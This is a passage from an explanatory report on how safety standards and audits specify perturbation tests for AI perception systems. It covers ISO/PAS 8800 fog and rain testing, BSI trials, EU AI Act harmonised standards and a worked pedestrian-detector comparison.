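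Developers must turn general safety goals into requirements that they can test. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for this step, including the definition of the input space, safety analyses of the AI system and weaknesses found during operation. For example, if cars on the road miss signs in spray from lorries, the next set of requirements should cover spray.

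*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by the British Standards Institution, contains many of the binding provisions. Each AI safety requirement must trace back to a requirement or assumption from outside the AI system, a critical scenario, or a possible cause of failure. The manufacturer must justify these requirements, analyse its datasets for gaps that could lead to a violation, and specify how it will prevent or mitigate those gaps.

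ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass or fail criteria for every test case of an AI component. The manufacturer must test the components that can run alone, then the integrated AI system, and then confirm that the safety requirements hold once the system is in the vehicle. If the AI meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system. A detector that fails in dense fog can therefore still be used in a car if the rest of the car can handle the failure.

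None of the ISO/PAS 8800 requirements that Hawkins lists sets a physical strength for perturbations, but one restricts the strength at which a tester can stop. The manufacturer must derive test cases with an appropriate combination of methods from ISO 26262, including boundary value analysis. If the manufacturer has specified an ODD that includes rain up to 20 mm per hour, this method calls for tests at and around 20 mm per hour. A manufacturer that stopped at 10 mm per hour would have trouble claiming that it had adequately verified the requirement within the specified input space, which ISO/PAS 8800 also requires. The words "appropriate" and "adequately" still leave room for argument.

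The contents list has no heading for a catalogue of perturbations, though it includes subclauses on threshold design, methods for testing AI components, and virtual versus physical tests. All eight annexes, including one on typical metrics, are informative, so they can't set binding severity levels. ISO refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 for more on robustness, but that is a technical report and can't set binding levels either.

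### A stop-sign detector in fog

Hawkins's example is a camera system that detects road signs. The vehicle-level analysis determines how many missed stop signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles. The engineers use this number to derive three requirements for the machine-learning component. One is that the component must correctly detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.

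How strict this requirement is depends on how the errors are distributed. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in a little under six seconds, so a camera taking ten frames per second captures the sign about 58 times. Over 100 signs, 5% of the frames is about 290. The car will still stop every time if the detector misses three frames of each sign. But if the detector misses all 58 frames of five signs, the car will run through five junctions, and the figure will still be 95%. Fog makes the second pattern more likely because it doesn't clear between one frame and the next. In fog, a requirement per sign would protect people better than one per frame.

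*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already broken the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this hasn't been done for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask the driver to take over. The stop-sign example supports the criticism, since Hawkins names the factors that relate missed signs to frames but doesn't do the calculation. If the error rates are derived incorrectly, the car can be too dangerous even when the component passes every perturbation test.

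The developers translate the three requirements into a single metric, *mean average precision*, which combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates them. It must be at least 0.90, including under the conditions in this table. The last column adds a physical quantity that could express the severity of each condition.

| Condition | Steps in the example | Physical quantity |
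|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | Rain rate in mm per hour |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | Visibility in metres |
| Glare | none, 0, 30, 60 | Angle of the light, already used |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | Illuminance in lux |
| Obscured sign | none, 10%, 50% | Share of the sign covered, already used |
| Damaged sign | none, minor, severe | No obvious one |

Hawkins calls the table simplified, but it still produces 1,728 combinations, and the example requires data for each "viable" one. The completeness check applies to all 43 classes of sign in the dataset, so one picture for every combination and class would come to 74,304 pictures, compared with the roughly 52,000 in the dataset. Many combinations are impossible, such as bright sunlight in the dark, but the developers have to decide which ones to exclude.

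Too few of the pictures show heavy rain, so the developers in the example create additional pictures, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. People who took no part in developing the model then assemble the verification data. They add pictures from the extremes of each range and pictures of combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

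Fog is especially difficult for this vehicle's sensors, and Hawkins wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver. The test uses a haze filter whose strength the tester can raise step by step. The selected model keeps a precision of 0.90 up to a strength of 0.5.

The example doesn't relate 0.5 to the four steps for fog, or report how human drivers performed. If "high" fog corresponds to a strength of 0.5, the detector meets its robustness requirement. If it corresponds to 0.6, it doesn't, and the engineers have to improve the detector or, as Hawkins suggests, negotiate a new requirement under which the system operates only up to a certain level of fog.

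### Fog in metres

ISO 34503 gives a structure for specifying an ODD, and the stop-sign example uses it. Such a specification can state the worst conditions in physical units, for example rain up to 20 mm per hour and visibility of at least 100 metres. A tester then knows how severe to make the perturbations, and a buyer can compare the limits with weather records.

For fog, there is a simple law that connects the unit with the picture. Contrast decreases exponentially with distance, and meteorologists commonly define visibility V as the distance at which 5% of it is left. The share of contrast that remains at distance d is therefore about

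e^(−3d/V)

| Visibility | Contrast left at 80 metres | Contrast left at 20 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 30% | 74% |
| 100 metres | 9% | 55% |
| 50 metres | 1% | 30% |

If visibility is 50 metres, a camera image contains almost no information about a sign 80 metres away, so even a very good model is unlikely to detect it. Engineers can conclude that the car has to drive more slowly, so that it can still stop in time when it detects the sign from a shorter distance. They couldn't conclude this from a haze strength of 0.5, because it doesn't give a distance.

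A single filter strength may not correspond to one kind of fog. Many simple haze filters mix every pixel with the same share of white or grey, so a strength of 0.5 leaves half the contrast everywhere. By the formula, this is right for a sign 80 metres away if visibility is about 350 metres, and for a sign 20 metres away if it is about 87 metres. A picture with signs at both distances would therefore show two different fogs. A better filter needs the distance to each object, which a tester can measure with a laser scanner or take from a simulator.

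Measuring a condition in physical units doesn't always describe it fully. An average of 10 lux can come from even street lighting or from the headlights of one oncoming car, and a camera will respond very differently to the two. *Robustness testing of AI systems*, a case study by BSI and the company LatticeFlow, shows how much the distribution of light can matter. The testers trained two networks to recognise German traffic signs and chose perturbations to suit road conditions. They counted a picture as robust only if the network gave the right answer for every variation within the permitted range.

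When whole pictures were brightened or darkened evenly, 93.9% of them were robust for one network and 96.6% for the other. When some parts of a picture could become brighter and others darker, the scores fell to 37.4% and 56.1%. Uneven changes resemble real lighting more closely because surfaces absorb and reflect light differently.

Part of this fall comes from the scoring. Uneven changes include all the even ones and many more, so the search has more chances to find one that causes an error. The result doesn't mean that shadows would make the network misread half of all signs on the road. But a developer who tested only even changes in brightness would have missed the weakness.

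### Checking a filter against real weather

A fog filter that calculates contrast correctly still leaves out much of fog's effect, such as moisture collecting on the windscreen and the camera adjusting its exposure. A manufacturer that relies on a filter therefore has to show that the model responds to filtered images as it does to images of real fog.

One way to check a fog filter is to photograph the same stretch of road in clear weather and in fog, measuring the visibility with an instrument. The tester then applies the filter to the clear pictures, set to the same visibility, and compares how often the model fails on each set. If the model misses 12% of the signs in real fog but only 4% in the filtered pictures, the filter is too mild, and passing the filtered test is weak evidence that the model will work in real fog. The comparison needs to cover several visibilities, because a filter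 can be accurate for thin fog but not for dense fog.

The stop-sign example has a weaker check. People examine a random sample of the AI-generated pictures to make sure they are relevant and accurate. This will catch obvious errors, such as rain falling upwards, but it may miss a faint regularity in the raindrops that a person would never notice and a neural network might depend on.

A model can also overfit to a filter, much as in the Fraunhofer catalogue's rotation example. In the stop-sign example, the developers add artificial fog to their data and the testers use artificial haze, possibly from the same software. Results from BSI and LatticeFlow suggest that this can happen. Both networks they tested had been trained with small random rotations and changes of colour and brightness, and both coped well with these kinds of perturbation. BSI and LatticeFlow concluded that a network's strengths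 partly match what it has seen in training.

Real recordings avoid these problems, but they are expensive, and the same weather can't be reproduced on demand. A sensible compromise is to use the filter for the many combinations and reserve real fog for checking the filter and the limits of the ODD. ISO/PAS 8800's requirement to test the AI within the vehicle system also helps, because a problem such as moisture on the windscreen may first appear in those tests.

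Testing combined perturbations is one area where artificial perturbations are hard to replace. In the BSI case study, 94.7% of images were robust to shifting and 93.0% to scaling, but only 85.5% were robust to both together. If the two kinds of failure were independent, about 88% would have been robust to both. Testing each perturbation separately would therefore have slightly overestimated robustness to the combination, even if the separate results were multiplied.

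### BSI's audits with ZF and TÜViT

BSI also worked with ZF, a car parts supplier, on how an auditor could test automotive AI. BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), which presents the project's final results, covers only certain aspects of automotive AI because there are so many applications. The partners compiled 50 requirements. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023), Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues from ZF, BSI and the testing company TÜViT tried out three of these requirements on a model that recognises traffic signs.

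The requirements borrow their risk levels from ISO 26262, which rates hazards from ASIL A, the lowest, to ASIL D. Requirement 7 is "highly recommended" at all four levels. Under it, the system's performance must stay within the allowed worst-case error, and the worst case can be weather, lighting or an attack. The requirement doesn't specify these further, so the evaluators first choose the parameters and justify them. They then describe the procedure, run the test and give a pass or fail verdict.

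For the trial, Alagarswamy and colleagues chose heavy rain as the worst case and an accuracy above 90% as the pass mark. They reasoned that heavy rain is common in Germany and that 90% is reliable enough for a system that only assists the driver. They used a filter from a public software library to add rain to 2,580 pictures. The model classified about 79% of them correctly, so it failed.

With this many pictures, the margin of error is less than two percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the result, but the strength of the rain might. The rain setting and the pass mark were only examples. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that experts would have to assess whether the strength and structure of the drops are representative, and that in a real audit experts would also have to justify the pass mark. A single setting of a rain filter also isn't strictly a worst case, because the tester could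 always have added more rain or made the scene completely dark.

Alagarswamy and colleagues repeated the test with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps, and accuracy fell to about 21%. The perturbation budget was 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget applies to each pixel, as is common, the attack could change every pixel by almost a third of the full range, which anyone would notice. They add that attacks on real objects are a bigger threat than attacks on stored pictures, and more important to test against.

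Stickers on road signs may fall under both safety and cybersecurity standards. In the earlier BSI study, the two networks were robust to a single sticker, placed anywhere on the sign at varying sizes and angles, for only 33.8% and 27.2% of the pictures. Such stickers are common in cities. If a football fan puts one on a stop sign, it is part of the vehicle's surroundings, which ISO 21448 covers. If somebody puts it in the same spot to deceive cars, it is probably a matter for the cybersecurity standard. The camera image is the same in both cases, so a manufacturer would do well to test stickers once and use the results for both standards.

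The main difference from ISO/PAS 8800 is that the BSI trial makes choosing the perturbations and pass marks part of the audit, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 has the manufacturer derive them from its own analysis. An independent auditor has no reason to favour rain conditions that the model can handle, but may know less than the manufacturer about the camera and the roads where it will be used. This is presumably why Alagarswamy and colleagues want experts involved whenever the parameters require them.

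A follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, had the task of developing concrete test criteria and recommendations, according to B2B Cyber Security, a trade publication.

### Current editions and vehicle approval

ISO 21448 is still in its first edition. ISO/PAS 8800 appeared less than two years ago, but the Serbian standards institute, ISS, already lists it as due for revision. According to DIN, ISO began a project titled *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* in June 2026. The title suggests it will cover perturbation tests more directly, but the planned document, ISO/TR 25026, is another technical report, so its metrics won't be mandatory.

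ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. A manufacturer of a self-driving car would use ISO/TS 5083 for the whole vehicle and ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI inside it. As a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083 can set requirements, unlike its predecessor, ISO/TR 4804, which was a technical report. ISO/TS 5083 was still in preparation when ISO/PAS 8800 came out, and ANSI, the American standards institute, now lists it in its web store.

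None of these documents determines whether a car may be sold. In the EU, a new vehicle must first pass type approval, which is based on two EU regulations and on rules from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Alagarswamy and colleagues found in 2023 that no approval rules were tailored to AI in vehicles, and that UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, doesn't consider AI.

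BSI has since tried to change this. In January 2025 it submitted two documents to GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, according to the page *Federal Office for Information Security* in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle regulations. The documents concern a technical guideline on how to derive AI security requirements for cars and evaluate them in practice. Submitting a guideline doesn't make it binding, but GRVA prepares the UN rules, so a perturbation test that its members adopted could become a condition for selling a car.

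## The case for fixing perturbations in sector-specific standards

Most of the documents described so far let the provider choose the perturbations. In November 2025, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argued in *Lost in Vagueness* that such general standards leave too much to interpretation. They want standards bodies to write a taxonomy of perturbations for each sector, link it to suitable tests and thresholds, and keep the tests current in a shared repository. This matters most in the EU, where a robustness standard will eventually help determine whether a provider may sell a high-risk AI system.

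### What a harmonised standard does under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts extensive duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants or detects cancer. An app that diagnoses potato leaves would probably not be classed as high-risk. Under Article 15, a high-risk system needs an appropriate level of robustness throughout its life cycle and must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Tamponi and colleagues criticise the article for setting no parameters, metrics or thresholds. A provider could stop its blur test at level 2 or 5 and call either choice appropriate.

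*Harmonised standards* are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission requests them from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and the EU's Official Journal publishes them once they are ready. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a system that conforms to the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Providers that don't use the standard must show compliance in some other way. The Commission's *General FAQ* promotes this presumption of conformity as a source of legal certainty.

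The presumption makes the provider's freedom to choose perturbations matter more. If a harmonised standard only required providers to choose perturbations, give reasons and meet their own thresholds, a provider that chose mild blur could conform. An authority that later saw the system fail on ordinary pictures would then have to overcome the presumption. For most uses listed in Annex III to the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Nobody outside the company therefore has to accept its reasons before the system goes on sale, whereas a Fraunhofer assessor can reject a weak justification.

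### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues divide the choice into "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that should stay stable, and "robustness to what", the changes it should withstand.

Their examples for the first part show why no single metric suits everyone. A filter that selects harmless videos for children should let through very few harmful ones, even if it also blocks many acceptable ones. A shop may want a shoplifting detector to catch most thieves and tolerate false alarms. When testing under fog or blur, the filter's developers should therefore check mainly how many harmful videos get through, and the shop should check mainly how many thieves the detector misses.

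Resistance to attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but not necessarily for a model that epidemiologists use to forecast the spread of a virus. Tamponi and colleagues say that the use case, the data and the model narrow down which perturbations are relevant. For example, a system that reads CT scans may have to cope with different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses, and a text classifier with changed characters, words or sentences.

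A sector standard can't easily account for differences between models. Tamponi and colleagues mention batch normalisation, a common training technique that can improve accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to attacks. A standards committee can foresee which scanners hospitals use, but not how each provider will build its network. A sector list could therefore cover the use case and much of the data, but the provider would still have to look for weaknesses specific to its own model.

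### Two medical image classifiers

Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies to show how much the right test depends on context. Both studies use convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image model, to detect disease.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Stained tissue on microscope slides | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
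| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | Other X-rays from Shenzhen, and a US collection |
| Perturbation | Six attacks, each at three strengths | The change from Chinese to US data |
| Metric | AUROC before and after, and the attacks' success rate | AUROC before and after |

AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

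Tamponi and colleagues attribute the difference to the risks of each setting. They consider deliberate manipulation plausible in digital pathology, whereas the X-ray model has to work on a different population from the one in its training data. Either study would satisfy a general standard that required only "a robustness test".

But researchers choose tests partly according to what they want to study, so the comparison doesn't show that each classifier needed only the test it received. The kidney classifier would also receive slides from laboratories that stain tissue differently, and somebody could manipulate an X-ray to support a false insurance claim. If a standard for medical imaging had required both kinds of test, each study would have had to add the one it left out. This supports a common minimum more than different tests for each use.

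The comparison also raises a problem for sector standards. Both systems belong to the same sector, perform the same kind of task and use the same kind of network. If they do need very different tests, "healthcare" and even "medical imaging" are too broad for a single list of perturbations. Standards bodies would need separate lists for tissue slides and chest X-rays, then more for skin photographs and retinal scans.

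The tuberculosis test also shows that a standard must do more than name a perturbation. The Shenzhen data contain confirmed cases of tuberculosis, while the American data contain features associated with the disease, along with other lung abnormalities. A fall in AUROC between the two could therefore come from different patients, X-ray machines or labels. A standard that listed "data from another country" would allow all three to vary at once. To produce comparable results, it would also have to specify how doctors label the X-rays, or supply a reference dataset.

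A model can also fail without any change in its AUROC. Suppose a model scores healthy patients between 0.10 and 0.30 and ill ones between 0.50 and 0.70, and the hospital treats every score above 0.40 as a positive result. In another hospital, darker X-rays raise every score by 0.25. The model still ranks every ill patient above every healthy one, so AUROC remains 1 and the measured performance drop is zero. But the healthy patients now score between 0.35 and 0.55, and if their scores are evenly spread, three quarters of them get a false alarm. A sector standard could reveal such failures by requiring providers to report missed cases and false alarms at the cutoff doctors will use. This requirement would be easier to agree on than a list of perturbations, and it would probably stay valid for longer.

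### What the Commission and its researchers asked for

Tamponi and colleagues summarise the Commission's May 2023 standardisation request, M/593, as requiring standards to address risks common to AI systems and, where relevant, to give specifications for particular domains and uses. The specifications must be concrete and verifiable and include testing procedures. Where a standard can't cover every intended purpose, it should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them.

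The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), by contrast, wants a small number of *horizontal* requirements, which apply across all sectors, and sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary. It still expects the horizontal requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to guide providers in selecting tests. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

A single standard can set procedural rules across sectors. A rule that the provider must set its threshold before the test and disclose the development results it had already seen works equally well for a credit model and an X-ray classifier, and an assessor can check it. Tamponi and colleagues are largely right about the content of the test, because no single rule can specify for both providers which disturbances to apply and how strongly.

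However, the range of options in M/593 is much less than the compulsory list they would like. A general standard could satisfy that part of the request with an annex that describes blur, noise and compression for images, and accents and background noise for speech, with a physical unit for each where one exists. CEN and CENELEC already divide some of their work by type of data. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists prEN 18281, a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. Dividing robustness standards in a similar way would require far fewer documents than dividing them by sector, but would provide less guidance specific to hospitals or banks.

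The Commission also judges finished drafts against a checklist, which, according to Tamponi and colleagues, requires that the mandatory parts leave no room for arbitrary choices. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 would have difficulty meeting this requirement because it does not define which combinations are "meaningful".

### The draft on robustness and its new number

Until early 2026, CEN and CENELEC were writing a single standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, expected it to become the foundational standard for assessing both. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) reported that the working group had dealt with the last requests for changes and was about to send its final version to the Commission. The public enquiry, in which outsiders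 can comment, was to follow.

By July, the number prEN 18229-2 belonged to a draft on transparency, and Portail Qualité listed no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* project page shows that robustness is now a separate Part 5, which began on 4 August 2026, the same starting date DIN gives for Part 4, on accuracy. DIN's page for Part 2 still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency, so that draft probably won't help readers looking for perturbation tests.

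DIN offers no draft of Part 5 yet. ETUC says all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, so a provider outside the committee can't find out whether Part 5 will list perturbations, require a method for choosing them or leave the choice open.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by asking the committee to form a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts, as their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced. They wanted the standards to be available by the end of 2026. As of October 2026, the European Parliament counted one harmonised standard, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC have also adopted ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, but only as a technical report.

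The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the obligations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. The rules for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, were due in August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, were due in August 2027 and now apply from 2 August 2028.

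Part 5 may not be ready even by the new dates. The project for Part 2 began in September 2025, and DIN dates its draft January 2027, about 16 months later. At the same pace, a draft of Part 5 would appear around December 2027, just as the first obligations start. The quality management standard took about nine more months to go from the end of its enquiry to publication as a harmonised standard. Part 5 could take much less time, because the working group already had a complete text on robustness in February. If it doesn't, providers of recruitment software will have to satisfy Article 15 without a presumption of conformity.

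In the meantime, some will turn to national guides, which already contain figures for perturbation tests. AESIA's non-binding guide describes a system that classifies complaints as true or false. The tester selects equal numbers of both, replaces 5% of the words at random with words from a general Spanish vocabulary and checks whether the classification changes. That replaces ten words in a 200-word complaint, and if one of them is "stole", the correct classification may change too. Real complainants are also more likely to misspell words or write in dialect than to insert random words.

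AESIA offers this only as an illustration. It also illustrates robustness with a picture of a car rotated by 5 degrees, the same example that ISO/IEC 24029-2 uses. When examples are repeated like this, an arbitrary number can become customary without anyone having argued for it. A list whose authors had to defend every figure would give providers better guidance.

### How far a cybersecurity standard goes in listing attacks

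The European drafts have progressed further on attacks. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on the cybersecurity of AI systems, went to enquiry in May 2026. It supports Article 15(5) of the Act and covers manipulated training data, manipulated models, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each of these, its contents list has subclauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control.

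The standard names adversarial examples as a family of perturbations, but it gives providers less help with choosing their strength. CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour, without giving a measure of "small". The testing clause has headings for identifying the relevant attacks, designing the test and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. This resembles the threat model in DIN SPEC 92001-2. The subclause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it can't contain pass marks for many sectors.

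Annex D of the draft contains a normative list of the assets that belong to an AI system, but the examples of threats are in an informative annex. Providers can also use another measure in place of a technique that isn't reasonably attainable, if they justify this in the technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC give the plausible reason that techniques and tools are still evolving and aren't equally mature for all types of AI.

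The kidney cancer study shows how much more specific a list could be. It names six attacks (FGSM, PGD, FAB, Square Attack, AutoAttack and AdvDrop), each at three strengths, for a total of 18 tests. These tests overlap, because FGSM is essentially PGD reduced to a single step and AutoAttack already includes versions of FAB and Square Attack. A committee that required "at least six attacks" could therefore get less varied testing than it expected. If it named the six instead, it would have to revise the list whenever somebody published a stronger attack.

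### Ageing lists and the shared repository

Tamponi and colleagues accept that fixed standards become outdated, and cite a warning that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. If the working group had fixed a list of attacks in the text it finished in early 2026, the list would have been almost two years old when the first obligations applied.

One proposal is for the European standards organisations to run a repository that links risks to recommended tests, benchmarks and mitigation measures. It would also point to regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions. Providers could report their experience and propose new methods, which would count as informative until the next official update.

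The presumption of conformity comes from the published standard, and an informative entry in a repository can't change what that standard requires. A provider could therefore run the standard's outdated tests, ignore a stronger one that experts had recently added to the repository, and still benefit from the presumption. Making new entries binding at once would close this gap, but a company's proposal could then bind its competitors without the usual consensus.

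As a compromise, the standard could require each provider to consult the repository on a stated date and explain why it left out any test listed for its type of system. The list could then change without a new edition of the standard. This requirement would also shift the burden of argument to the provider from the assessor, who bears it under the ISO/IEC draft.

Accidental disturbances change much more slowly than attacks. Microscope slides will still be out of focus in ten years, and X-ray machines will still produce noise. A committee could safely put accidental disturbances in the standard and keep attacks in the repository. It would occasionally have to adjust the severity levels, for instance when hospitals buy better scanners.

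### Training to the test and missing hazards

Providers who know the list of perturbations will train their models on it. This can help, since a model that has seen many blurred slides may cope better with blurred slides from a real laboratory. But it becomes a problem if the model learns to handle only the blur that one program produces. A standard can reduce this risk by fixing the family of perturbations and the range of strengths, while leaving the exact settings and images to an assessor who keeps them secret until the test. That requires an independent assessor, which many uses in Annex III don't have.

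A list can also miss perturbations specific to one application. For example, pathologists sometimes mark slides with a pen, and air bubbles can form under the cover glass. A committee for medical imaging might think of neither, and a provider that had passed every listed test would have little reason to look further. Tamponi and colleagues ask for an "exhaustive" taxonomy in each domain but concede that identifying all possible risks is unrealistic. The standard would therefore need to state that the list is a minimum and that passing its tests doesn't replace the provider's own risk analysis.

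Writing the lists would take a lot of work. The European AI committee had 195 members and observers eligible for a survey in 2025, according to ETUC, and by July 2026 it had 35 documents in development. Its draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed its first vote, although it contained no pass marks. A list with pass marks would probably meet more resistance, because companies could work out in advance whether their products would fail.

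Some sectors may be willing to do this work themselves. ETUC notes that the healthcare industry is very active in AI standardisation, and in early 2026 ISO and IEC were voting on a new project about bias in AI used by healthcare organisations. Carmakers already have their own committees and describe conditions in units such as metres of visibility. Recruitment has no comparable tradition, and there is no physical unit for how unusual a CV's formatting is.

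### TÜV Austria's alternative: samples from a defined domain

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, takes another route. It has been developing an audit catalogue since 2019 with the machine-learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, base it on what they call functional trustworthiness, which has three requirements:

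1. The provider defines the application domain precisely, in statistical terms.
2. The risks determine the minimum performance, for every functional property that the tester can measure.
3. A statistical test checks this performance on independent samples from the domain.

The core of the approach is therefore testing on representative samples, which doesn't require a list of perturbations. If farmers, nurses or drivers produce blurred pictures, a random sample of their pictures will contain blur at its natural strength and frequency. It will also contain combinations, such as blur with poor light, without anyone having to decide which are meaningful. For the tuberculosis classifier, the tester would draw X-rays from the hospitals that will use it. An American hospital would then learn how well the model works for its patients, whatever the cause of any errors.

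Random samples test rare conditions poorly, as with fog in the carmakers' endurance drives. Suppose 1% of a hospital's X-rays come from portable bedside machines, and a model is wrong on 40% of these and 2% of the others. Its overall error rate is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.4%, so it passes if the limit is 3%. A random sample of 1,000 X-rays would include only about ten from portable machines. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate on portable X-rays is below 10%, the tester needs at least 29 of them with no mistakes, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. A random sample would need about 2,900 X-rays to include that many.

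A random sample from the domain also doesn't account for attacks, because an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. A sample drawn today also doesn't include machines introduced next year. Schweighofer and colleagues report that their audits found inadequate domain definitions and a lack of controls for drift, meaning changes in the inputs over time. They also found data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training and makes the results look too good.

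The provider keeps some freedom here as well, because it defines the domain. It can exclude portable machines, which removes their X-rays from the sample. If it includes them, it would be sensible to set a separate minimum for their X-rays and deliberately collect enough to meet it. But someone first has to know that portable machines produce different images, and a provider that employs no radiologist could learn this from a list written by the sector.

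## One system assessed under each document: what is fixed and what is left open

Applying all the documents to the same system makes their differences easiest to see. Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2024) compared seven assessment frameworks in *Trustworthy AI*, including the Fraunhofer catalogue, TÜV Austria's audit catalogue and the European Commission's self-assessment list, ALTAI. They found that some lack the detail an auditor needs to assess every dimension of trustworthiness. They think only applying the frameworks to many different AI systems can show whether the technical details are sufficient, too vague or too extensive.

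The example system is an invented pedestrian detector. Its provider sells a neural network to a carmaker, which connects it to a front camera so that the car brakes for people on the road. The carmaker intends the braking function for town streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h and with visibility of at least 100 metres. The provider also offers the network as a cloud service, and a city uploads video from its junctions to count pedestrians. The automotive guidance applies to the car and AIC4 to the cloud service, while the ISO/IEC, DIN and Fraunhofer documents can apply to both.

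### Nine decisions under eight documents

The table shows who makes each decision about the perturbation test. A question mark means the published contents lists and summaries don't settle the point. The last row is the worst-case requirement that BSI, ZF and TÜViT tried out on traffic signs. The last column shows only how strictly each document is worded.

| Document | Families named | Families required | Severity scale | Upper limit of severity | Combinations | Threshold | Who chooses | What to justify or record | Binding or advisory |
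|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Seven for images, as examples | None | ? | None required | None required | Depends on the case | Provider | Nothing required; typically a testing protocol | Informative only |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Lighting, weather and noise, as examples | None by name | None | None | "Meaningful" ones | Set before the test, number open | Provider | Risks, domain of use, data, threshold | Requirements, still a draft |
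| DIN SPEC 92001-2 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Provider, from its risk analysis | Likelihood and impact of risks | Requirements, sorted by priority |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Noise, delays, distortion, weather, adversarial examples, all as examples | Those expected in the application | Provider's own, in numbers where possible | Application boundary, set by the provider | In real-world tests of ordinary situations, where possible | One target per disturbance, number open | Provider | Metrics, targets, test data | Requirements, voluntary |
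| BSI AIC4 | Attacks | Attacks on the model | ? | ? | ? | Provider's own | Provider | Threats, countermeasures, limits of robustness | Criteria, voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Sensor and weather conditions | Triggering conditions the carmaker identifies | ? | Operational design domain and foreseeable misuse | ? | Derived from the acceptable risk of harm | Carmaker | Acceptance criterion | Requirements |
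| ISO/PAS 8800 | No catalogue | Those in the safety requirements | None set | Tests at and around the specified limit | ? | Pass or fail criteria for every test case | Carmaker | Safety requirements, gaps in the data | Requirements |
| BSI and ZF, requirement 7 | Weather, lighting, attacks | A worst case | None | The worst case, not defined further | None | Allowed worst-case error | Evaluator | Test parameters | "Highly recommended" |

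A document may still have a rule on a point marked with a question mark. DIN SPEC 92001-2, for instance, has 53 requirements, and some of them may well concern combinations or severity.

The metric is also left open, even where a document refers to other standards for it. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires metrics suited to the task and points to standards for classification, regression, clustering, recommendation and language processing, but not for finding people in images. The provider therefore has to decide, for example, how closely the detector's box must match a person before that person counts as found.

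### A mild plan and a road plan

Suppose the provider is considering two test plans. Both start from the same clear daytime pictures and measure *recall*, the share of pedestrians that the detector finds. A pedestrian counts as found if the detector's box and the correct one share at least half of the area that they cover together. In both plans, the detector passes if recall falls by no more than five percentage points in any test. The plans therefore differ only in their perturbations:

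- **Mild plan.** The tester adds sensor noise and blur separately, at levels 1 and 2 of the five-step scale common in research. This makes four tests.
- **Road plan.** The tester adds fog with visibilities of 400, 200 and 100 metres, and low sun at 30, 20 and 10 degrees from the camera's line of sight. The tester then combines every fog level with every sun angle, for a total of 15 tests.

Fog and sun occur together on real roads because morning fog is often shallow enough for the sun to shine through. The bright haze in front of the camera then hides people more than fog under a grey sky would. The road plan is severe but not impossible, since the formula for contrast in fog gives a person 30 metres ahead about 41% of their contrast at a visibility of 100 metres.

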